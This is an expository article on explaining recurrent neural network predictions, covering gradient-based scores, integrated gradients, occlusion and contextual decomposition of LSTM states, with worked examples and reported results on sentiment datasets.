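# Explaining the predictions of recurrent neural networks: decomposition, attention and auxiliary models

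## How a recurrent network reaches a prediction, and what it means to explain one

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and stores information about what it has read in a vector of numbers called its state. Engineers have used RNNs for speech, handwriting, translation and text classification, and newer designs such as Mamba and xLSTM still carry a state forward. In the simplest arrangement, the network computes its prediction from the last state alone. This makes it hard to explain why the network classified a review as negative, because the last state mixes information from every word in the review without marking which word each part came from.

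Three families of methods try to work backward from the prediction to the words. Decomposition methods rewrite the network's output as a sum of terms and assign each term to part of the input. Attention methods apply to networks that compute a weight for each position and use the weights to average the states. They treat each weight as a measure of that position's importance. Auxiliary-model methods train a second model to explain the first.

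### From words to a state

Each word enters the network as an embedding, a vector $x_t$ of typically a few hundred learned numbers. The plain recurrent step, as Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write it (with the letters slightly changed here), combines that vector with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

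$W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant vector, and $\tanh$ squashes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The first word's contribution passes through $\tanh$ again at every later step and can be lost along the way. Plain RNNs are also hard to train on long sequences.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, gives the network a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, that changes more gently. It also adds gates: vectors of values between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors coordinate by coordinate (written $\odot$) and so control how much of them passes. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, give the standard form in six equations, with both states set to zero before the first word:

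$$o_t = \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(V_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content computed at step $t$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the next step and the final classifier take as input.

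The 1997 design had no forget gate. Later researchers added one so that the network could reset its state. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard network with eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation (the $\tanh$ in the last line) were its most critical components. Both make predictions slightly harder to explain, because the forget gate is a multiplication and the output activation is a nonlinearity, the two kinds of operation that stop the contributions of different words from simply adding up.

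The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced, does a similar job with one state vector and two gates. In the version Du and colleagues use:

$$r_t = \sigma(V_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \sigma(V_u h_{t-1} + W_u x_t + b_u)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(r_t \odot V_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t + b_g)$$
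$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

When the reset gate $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate ignores what came before. The update gate $u_t$ mixes the old state with the candidate, so that keeping more of one means taking less of the other. (Cho and colleagues originally applied the reset gate to $h_{t-1}$ before the matrix multiplication. The last line, on which the explanation methods mostly work, is the same either way.)

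A bidirectional network runs two such networks over the same text, one from the first word to the last and one from the last to the first, and joins their final states end to end:

$$h = h_{T,\text{forward}} \oplus h_{1,\text{backward}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\oplus$ means concatenation. The network now reads each word twice, in a different context each time, and an explanation has to account for both readings.

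The output layer is simple by comparison. It multiplies the final state by one row of weights $W_c$ for each class $c$, which gives the class a score, its logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_c = W_c h_T, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

A word can raise the logit for "positive" and still lower the probability of "positive", if it raises the logit for "negative" more. Decomposition methods generally explain the logit, because the last step in computing it is a weighted sum, which is easy to divide into its terms.

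### Why a word has no obvious score

Murdoch and colleagues use the phrase "not worth the time" as a test case. When the LSTM reaches "worth", its hidden state already contains information about "not", so the input gate and the candidate at that step each depend on both words. The cell update multiplies the gate by the candidate.

Some made-up numbers for a single coordinate show what this does. Suppose that the input gate is 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from "worth" and 0.5 from the earlier state, and that the candidate is −0.7, made up of 0.2 from "worth" and −0.9 from the earlier state. Their product, −0.56, expands into four terms:

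$$(0.3 + 0.5)(0.2 - 0.9) = 0.06 - 0.27 + 0.10 - 0.45$$

The first term belongs to "worth" and the last to "not". The middle two are mixed terms, which belong to both words. If "worth" gets none of the mixed terms, its score is 0.06, mildly positive. If it gets half of them, the score is −0.025, and if it gets all of them, −0.11. The network's arithmetic is the same in each case, and the sign of the word's score depends on the convention for dividing the mixed terms.

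The mixed terms are a small example of an interaction, the part of a phrase's effect that is missing when its parts are scored separately. The example is simpler than a real network because it assumes that the gate splits into a share for each word. A real gate is $\sigma$ of a sum, which is not the sum of the $\sigma$s, so even the 0.3 and the 0.5 need a rule to produce them. After "worth", the forget gate also rescales the cell state at "the" and "time", by amounts that depend on those words and on everything before them.

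Murdoch and colleagues were dissatisfied that the four earlier methods they tried all scored "favorite" as negative or neutral in "used to be my favorite", although the word is strongly positive by itself (a linear classifier puts it in the 93rd percentile of words). Those scores are wrong if they are meant to show which way the word leans by itself, but they may be right if they are meant to show which way it pushed this prediction, coming after "used to be". For roughly this reason, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to using linear classifiers as a reference, since such classifiers ignore the sentence around the word, which the LSTM can take into account.

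### What counts as an explanation

An attribution assigns a number to each input, or group of inputs, for its share in one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of information. For a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. In text, each $x_i$ is one coordinate of one word's embedding, and most methods score a word by summing the attributions of its coordinates. Most papers show these scores as a heat map, with each word colored by its score.

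Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other, so the appeal of heat maps doesn't show that they are faithful.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted one of two artificial tokens into some movie reviews and labelled those reviews by the token alone, one token for negative and the other for positive. They then trained a bidirectional LSTM on the original and altered reviews together. On altered reviews it had never seen, the network was right at least 99.8% of the time, while a network trained only on the originals scored 50%, which is chance. So on those reviews the first network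 was following the token. A heat map that highlighted "wonderful" and "moving" in one of them would convince any reader but would be false, and a developer who trusted it would miss the shortcut the network had learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which they suggest may be worse than any other combination. They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose something, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead. How to do this remains unsettled. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied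 Explanations* calls it an open validation problem, because researchers have only proxies, each with its own assumptions, and results can change with the task and the model.

One of those assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, is that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Tests of heat maps usually rely on it, but in a recurrent network the mixed terms in "not worth" clearly violate it.

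Completeness is easier to check. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output under explanation, or, where there is a baseline, to the difference $F(x) - F(x')$. It sounds like a guarantee of honest accounting, and it is much less than that. Du and colleagues show why with a naive method that scores each word by the change in the hidden state at its step:

$$S(x_t) = W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

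When these are summed over the sentence, everything cancels except $W_c h_T$, the logit, so the method is complete. But it ignores forgetting. For example, suppose the first word brings the state of a GRU with a single state coordinate to 0.8. At the second word both gates are nearly 0, so the network replaces the old state with a new candidate, which happens to be 0.8 as well. Because the state has not changed, the naive method gives the whole prediction to the first word and nothing to the second, even though the final state comes almost entirely from the second word.

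Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a further property, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, however their internals differ. This property is a point of dispute between the families, since a method that follows one network's gates step by step need not satisfy it. That is a defect if the goal is to explain the function, but someone who wants to explain the computation may want different attributions for networks that compute the same function in different ways.

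### Four simple scores

Nearly every experiment on recurrent networks includes as comparisons four general-purpose scores that can be computed without special knowledge of gates. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$.

The gradient score measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's embedding. Arras and colleagues use the squared length of the gradient:

$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \rVert_2^2$$

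It is always positive, so it cannot separate words that support a class from words that oppose it. Its more serious trouble in an LSTM is that it fades for early inputs. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace the fading to the chain of derivatives that links the last state to an early one. Once the terms that pass through the weight matrices have died away, each link is approximately

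$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

Every factor here is at most 1, so a long product of them shrinks. The experiment that followed used sequences of 100 steps that were pure noise except for an informative block between steps 30 and 70. The LSTM classified 98.6% of them correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the overlap measure for its gradient map (0 for no overlap, 1 for identity) was 0.000. The measure is strict, since it reached only 0.019 even with the block at the very end and accuracy at 100%. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) reports the same bias toward late steps and finds that a changed training procedure removes it, but this doesn't help with a network already in use.

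Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself, which gives the score a sign:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \cdot x_t$$

It fails where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the input gets a score of 0 although it moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. The $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ of an LSTM flatten out in much the same manner. In the planted-token experiments of Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input found a single decisive token every time on the LSTM. When the token counted only in the presence of a second one, the share of planted tokens at the top of its ranking fell to 0.76 on short movie reviews and 0.35 on long ones. (The plain gradient stayed near 0.5 on all the two-token shortcuts,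 about what a method would get by finding one token of each pair.)

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat regions by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct value. The scores are always complete, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

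The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline, because no one knows which vector represents the absence of a word. In one of the planted-token tests, on toxic comments, Bastings and colleagues got a precision of 0.95 for an LSTM with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the vector for unknown words and 0.68 with the vector for padding. Murdoch and colleagues got reasonable values only after long experimentation and advice from the method's inventors, and settled on a row of periods as the baseline. The path from the baseline to the input is also a problem. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) notes that the points between two word vectors may not resemble any word in the network's training data. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients as the only acceptable method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of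 these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Occlusion is the most direct of the four. It replaces a word's embedding with zeros, runs the network again, and records the difference:

$$R_t = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

The weakness of occlusion, which Murdoch and colleagues call "leave one out", is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another, which they did almost without error. A good explanation should give all its weight to the two positions that held those numbers. Gradient times input put 98% of its weight there, but occlusion put only 25%. Arras and colleagues suggest this is probably because the networks were never trained on a sequence with one of its two numbers missing. On addition, where the order of the numbers makes no difference,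 occlusion was close to perfect.

### Two collections of reviews

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built one of them, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from 11,855 sentences of movie reviews (*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, 2013). They parsed every sentence into phrases and had three people rate each of the 215,154 phrases on a slider. The raters saw the phrases in random order, outside their sentences. The researchers then reduced the ratings to five classes, from very negative to very positive, but many experiments use a two-class version.

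The treebank is so popular in this research because its phrase ratings can be compared with the scores a method gives to phrases. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, though, agreement with the ratings is evidence of plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network treats phrases as people do.

The Yelp polarity dataset, from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), is larger, with 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, but has coarser labels, marking each review only as positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues describe three and four stars as positive, while Murdoch and colleagues say four and five, which fits a five-star scale better. Because the reviews average about 160 words, Murdoch and colleagues saved computing time by reporting explanations only for a sample of reviews with at most 40 words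 each.

A linear classifier comes close to the LSTM's accuracy on both collections. Murdoch and colleagues measured 87.2% accuracy for their LSTM on the treebank, against 83.2% for a model that ignores word order. On Yelp, the LSTM had an error of 4.6%, against 5.7% for a linear model of short word sequences. An explanation method that only found strongly worded adjectives would therefore look good on most of these reviews. Cases that would reveal differences between methods, such as negation, make up a small part of either collection.

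## Contextual decomposition: scoring words and phrases by splitting the LSTM's state

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018, scores a phrase by splitting the LSTM's state into two parts. The first part comes from the phrase alone, and the second contains everything else. At every word, the LSTM multiplies a gate by a candidate, which produces some terms that depend on two words at once. Terms that mix the phrase with other words go into the second part. The method grew out of cell decomposition, which scored only single words.

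### Cell decomposition and its rules

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, began by crediting each word with the change in the cell state at its step, scaled by the final output gate:

$$s_j = W_c\big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})]\big)$$

Like the naive scores built on changes in the hidden state, these add up to the logit but ignore forgetting, and they flagged many irrelevant words. (Murdoch and Szlam exponentiate them, so theirs multiply instead.)

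The remedy is to write the final cell state as a sum of what each step added, reduced by all the later forget gates:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

The term $e_j$ is whatever remains, at the end of the text, of the content that the network added at word $j$. A word's score is now the change in the $\tanh$ when its term joins those of the words before it:

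$$s_j = W_c\big(o_T \odot [\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{j-1})]\big)$$

To check the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to distill the LSTM into a list of rules. They collected phrases made up of consecutive high-scoring words, averaged each phrase's score over all its occurrences, and ranked the phrases by how strongly they favored one class over the other. The resulting classifier gives a review the class of the first phrase on the list that occurs in it. They did the same with scores from the plain state changes and from gradients. The third dataset in the table, WikiMovies, has over 100,000 questions about movies, which the network answers by picking a name or other entity out of Wikipedia articles.

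| Accuracy (%) | Yelp | Stanford treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from plain state changes | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Accounting for forgetting improved the rules on Yelp and WikiMovies but made them slightly worse on the short sentences of the treebank. The rules look sensible. For example, "definitely come back again" marks a positive Yelp review and "not worth the money" a negative one. They fail when the surrounding sentence changes the meaning, as in two reviews that the LSTM classified correctly. "Gets the job done" is a rule for positive reviews, but it also matches a review that goes on to call the movie "a sleepy afternoon rental". The word "mess" wrongly marks "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as negative.

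The accuracies in the table measure agreement with the true labels, not with the LSTM. They show that the scores pick out predictive phrases, but only indirectly that the LSTM relied on those phrases. A Naive Bayes classifier, which doesn't use an LSTM, gets 82.6% on the treebank, better than any of the rule lists. Comparing the lists with each other is more informative, since only the scores differ.

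Cell decomposition has a deeper problem, separate from forgetting, because both $i_j$ and $g_j$ depend on the previous hidden state. When the LSTM reads "favorite" after "used to be", the content it adds at that step already reflects the earlier words. The method attributes all of that content to "favorite", so a strongly positive word can end up with a negative score.

### Splitting the state in two

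Contextual decomposition starts from a phrase, which can be a single word or a run of adjacent words, and splits both of the LSTM's vectors at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ part holds contributions that come solely from the phrase. The $\gamma$ part holds contributions that involve anything else, even partly. All four vectors start at zero. After the last word, the logit splits in the same way,

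$$W_c h_T = W_c \beta_T + W_c \gamma_T$$

and $W_c\beta_T$ is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues read it as they would a coefficient in logistic regression, because it enters the softmax in the same position.

Carrying the split from one step to the next means getting it through the gates. Suppose for the moment that there is a way to divide a gate's value into shares, one for each of the terms inside it. For the input gate this gives

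$$i_t = L_\sigma(b_i) + L_\sigma(V_i \gamma_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(V_i \beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(W_i x_t)$$

where $L_\sigma$ marks the share that each term receives. The forget gate and the candidate split the same way, with $L_{\tanh}$ for the candidate. The cell update then becomes a product of sums, which expands into separate terms: sixteen for $i_t \odot g_t$ and eight for $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$.

At a word inside the phrase, a product goes to $\beta$ if both its factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias (the learned constants $b$). It goes to $\gamma$ if either factor comes from outside the phrase. It also goes to $\gamma$ if both factors are biases, since that product would be there whatever the phrase was. Write $P_f$, $P_i$ and $P_g$ for the phrase's shares of the forget gate, input gate and candidate, so that for instance $P_i = L_\sigma(W_i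 x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i \beta_{t-1})$, and $B_f$, $B_i$ and $B_g$ for the shares of the biases. Then

$$\beta_t^c = (P_f + B_f) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + P_i \odot (P_g + B_g) + B_i \odot P_g$$

and $\gamma_t^c$ is the remainder of $c_t$. At a word outside the phrase the formula is the same, except that the current word's own shares drop out of $P_f$, $P_i$ and $P_g$ and count as outside.

The hidden state needs one more step. The method divides $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts and multiplies each by the whole output gate:

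$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

Murdoch and colleagues found that dividing the output gate too brought no improvement, so they left it undivided. Because that gate depends on every word so far, the description "solely from the phrase" is a little too strong.

The invented numbers for "not worth" show how the rule works. In one coordinate, the gate times the candidate was

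$$(0.3 + 0.5)(0.2 - 0.9) = 0.06 - 0.27 + 0.10 - 0.45$$

with the first number in each bracket from "worth" and the second from "not". If the chosen phrase is "worth", only 0.06 goes to $\beta$. If it is "not", $\beta$ gets −0.45. If it is "not worth", all four terms are internal to the phrase and $\beta$ gets the full −0.56. The two single-word scores sum to −0.39, and the missing −0.17 is the two mixed terms, which is the interaction between the words.

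So the scores of single words generally don't add up to the logit, and contextual decomposition is not complete in the usual sense. A phrase's part and the remainder always do add up to it. The lack of completeness is a drawback for someone who wants a heat map that accounts for the whole prediction, but it makes the method useful for finding interactions, because word scores that added up exactly would include the interactions without showing them separately.

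### Dividing an activation into shares

The remaining gap is $L$, the rule that divides a $\tanh$ or a $\sigma$ among the terms inside it. Cell decomposition adds the terms one at a time, in the order of the words, and gives each term the change it causes. But the current word, the phrase's part of the old state and the rest of the old state all enter the gate together, with no natural order. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average over all possible orders. With two terms there are two orders, and the first term's share is

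$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

For example, $\tanh(1 + (-0.5))$ is 0.462. If the 1 is added first, it raises the value from 0 to 0.762, and the −0.5 then lowers it by 0.300. If the −0.5 is added first, it lowers the value from 0 to −0.462, and the 1 then raises it by 0.924. The average contribution is 0.843 for the 1 and −0.381 for the −0.5, which sum to the original 0.462.

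This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. Computing it is slow with many players, but a gate has at most four terms and therefore at most 24 orders. The method applies it to one activation at a time, so the result only approximates the phrase's Shapley value in the whole network.

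Murdoch and colleagues report better results when the bias always comes first. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that this inflates the bias's share, since it no longer depends on how large the other terms are, and they use all the orders instead. Suppose a bias and a word each contribute 1. The value is $\tanh(2)$, or 0.964, and averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.482. With the bias first, the bias gets 0.762 and the word only 0.202, because the curve is flatter between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1.

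### The sentiment experiments

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on the treebank and on Yelp. They first measured how well each method's scores for single words correlated with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order.

| Correlation with logistic regression | Stanford treebank | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
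| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition ranked first on the treebank and second on Yelp, where the cell decomposition it was meant to replace ranked first. The ranking also depends on the network. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of comparison on their own LSTMs. Contextual decomposition scored slightly below occlusion on the treebank (0.62 against 0.65) and above it on Yelp (0.75 against 0.69).

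It isn't obvious that a high correlation is good. One reason to think so is that people generally trust the coefficients of an accurate linear model, and this one is nearly as accurate as the LSTM. But Arras and colleagues object that linear models ignore context, so if the LSTM has learned something that a list of word weights cannot express, a faithful explanation should differ from the list. They extend the objection to phrases, because scores from a linear model of short word sequences and human ratings of phrases also leave out the rest of the sentence.

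I think the objection has less force against contextual decomposition than against most methods, though it has some.

 The method sets out to isolate what a phrase contributes apart from its context, so a reference that ignores context is at least the right kind of target. But a method with that aim will tend to score well on such a test whether or not the part it isolates is the part that decided the prediction. Arras and colleagues ran a test without a linear model, removing up to three words from each sentence in order of their scores and measuring the loss of accuracy. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal by occlusion scores 100, contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient times input 66. (It did much worse on their subtraction task, where the right answer is known.)

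The experiments on phrases are closer to the method's purpose. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. To test whether this holds generally, Murdoch and colleagues searched Yelp for phrases of at most five words that contain a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment, as judged by a linear model. A method that can distinguish positive from negative shorter phrases should give the positive ones higher scores. The two sets of scores were nearly identical for all four rival methods but clearly separate for contextual decomposition.

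They repeated the test on longer passages from the treebank, using its human ratings. They looked for reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text goes against the overall verdict. In one, the reviewer writes that "it's easy to love Robin Tunney" before complaining that her choices get harder and harder to understand. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how well each method separated the positive passages from the negative ones. It ranges from 0 (no separation in the expected direction) to 1 (no overlap).

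| Method | Separation of positive and negative passages |
|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages, and cell decomposition scored the negative passages higher than the positive ones, although both methods had seemed to work reasonably well on single words.

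This is the 2018 paper's best evidence for the method, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. For every rival except occlusion, Murdoch and colleagues scored a passage by summing its words' scores, which already include the words' interactions with the rest of the review. A positive passage in a negative review may well have pushed this particular prediction down, for example by setting up the "but" that follows. The ratings can't show whether it did, because they came from people who saw each phrase outside its sentence. In his thesis, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) describes validation as a recurring challenge, with each new method needing a new evaluation scheme.

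### Negation and other interactions

Because contextual decomposition can score a phrase as well as its parts, it gives a direct measure of their interaction. For two adjacent phrases $p$ and $q$, with $\phi$ for the score, the interaction is

$$I(p, q) = \phi(pq) - \phi(p) - \phi(q)$$

Murdoch and colleagues used contextual decomposition to test whether their LSTM had learned negation. They searched the treebank's training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words that open with a word such as "not", "never" or "lacks" followed by something positive or negative. From each phrase's score they subtracted the scores of the negation word and the part it negates, which left a score for the interaction between the two. The interaction scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly distinct from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both groups lay at the outer edges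 of the range for all short phrases. So the network does more than add the effects of the negation word and the part it negates. Occlusion, the only other method compared that can produce such scores, found some of these interactions, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

The vector $\beta_T$ is also useful before the output layer reduces it to a score. Murdoch and colleagues averaged it over all occurrences of a word or two-part interaction and looked for the nearest neighbors of each average. They report only anecdotal results, in which the neighbors of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging".

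Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned the same idea into a measure of how much two sets of words depend on each other. If $\beta_A$ is the part of the hidden state due to the words in $A$, the measure is

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert_2}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert_2}$$

For the invented numbers above it is 0.17 / 0.56, or about 0.30. Saphra and Lopez computed this ratio for pairs of words in an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word. Among pairs the same number of words apart, the ratio was generally lower when the words were further apart in the sentence's grammatical structure. An LSTM reads text as a flat sequence, so this suggests the model had learned some of that structure by itself.

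They also applied the decomposition to LSTMs trained on random sequences with one planted rule. After a certain opening symbol, a closing symbol always follows a fixed number of steps later, much as "or" follows "either". When the spans between the two symbols were familiar from elsewhere in the training data, the network failed to predict the closing symbol across new spans. But the opening symbol's own part of the state did predict it, and began to do so earlier in training than in a network trained on unfamiliar spans. The decomposition thus showed something the output alone would not have revealed, that the network had learned the connection but tied it closely to the familiar spans.

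### Which interactions belong to the phrase

All of these results depend on assigning mixed terms to $\gamma$. Jumelet and colleagues treat that rule as one of several options. They merge the current word into either the phrase's part or the outside part before dividing the gates. This leaves fifteen terms in the cell update, five of which the original rule assigns to the phrase.

Their objection comes from the grammar of sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", where the form of the verb depends on "boys" but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. Those words act through the gates, and the original rule assigns to $\gamma$ whatever "boys" contributes through a gate that they control. Jumelet and colleagues therefore credit the phrase with any product of its own content and a gate controlled by words outside it. Products of outside content and a gate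 that the phrase controls stay in $\gamma$. The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backward through the network.

In the "not worth" example, "worth" now gets 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, and "not" gets −0.45 − 0.27 = −0.72. The scores sum to the full product, −0.56, so at this step they are complete and the interaction between the words is zero. The better rule depends on whether one wants to follow information from a word to the output or find which words the network combined.

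Jumelet and colleagues recomputed an LSTM language model's predictions from only selected parts of its state. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, the whole model chose the right verb form 92.0% of the time. Using only the subject's part raised this to 100%. With a singular subject and a plural noun, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.3%. Using only the part due to the bias terms gave the right form for 98.8% of these singular subjects and none of the plural ones. The model defaults to the singular unless the subject provides evidence for the plural. Frequency alone doesn't explain this default, because the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training data.

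They found a similar default for gender. In sentences about two people described with words like "bride", the model scored "he" above "she" only 1.2% of the time. When both people had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse, it scored "he" higher 84.6% of the time. A heat map of the input words could not show where this default comes from, because the default is stored in constants that are not tied to any word.

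The results depend on the conventions, sometimes heavily. On the simplest sentences with a singular subject, the subject's part without any bias terms predicted the right verb 69.7% of the time when Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orders, and 7.7% when they put the bias first. They noticed the effect only after the paper had been reviewed. Their broad conclusion about defaults held under both conventions, but the individual figures mean little unless one knows which convention produced them.

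### How far a phrase's score depends on its context

Jin and colleagues raise a different problem. The score that is supposed to come only from the phrase still changes with the words around it, because it is averaged over orders. In the example of $\tanh(1 + (-0.5))$, let the 1 be the phrase and the −0.5 everything else. The phrase's share is 0.843. If the rest of the sentence contributes −2 instead, the phrase's share falls to 0.482, even though the phrase is the same. Saphra and Lopez make the same point about their own measure. The two parts of the state add up to the whole with an average error below 0.001%, but this doesn't show whether the division between the phrase and its interactions is right.

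Jin and colleagues argue that this undermines the interaction score. In game theory, the interaction of two players is what they achieve together beyond what each would add without the other. This definition only makes sense if the value of the first player alone does not depend on the second, but in $I(p, q)$ the score of $p$ already depends on $q$.

Their solution is to score the phrase in many contexts and average. A language model generates replacements for the words around the phrase (they used 20 samples, replacing ten neighboring words), and the method averages over the results. They apply this in two ways. Sampling and contextual decomposition keeps the split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but changes the rule for activations. If $z$ is the total input to the activation in a sampled context, the phrase's share becomes

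$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(z) - \sigma(z - \beta)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ stands for whichever activation is in use. Sampling and occlusion is simpler. In each sampled context it blanks out the phrase, records the change in the output, and averages the changes, so it needs no access to the gates.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM trained on the treebank. They measured how well each method's word scores correlated with those of a linear model, and how well its phrase scores correlated with the human ratings.

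| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| Phrase alone as input | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.723 | 0.565 |

Sampling helped, but giving the network the phrase without its sentence did almost as well on phrases. To show why this shortcut is unsafe, Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the same sentences plus single words with their labels reversed. The new LSTM classified full sentences as accurately as the first, but the shortcut's correlations dropped to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, because a lone word now triggered behavior that never occurs in a sentence. Both sampling methods stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

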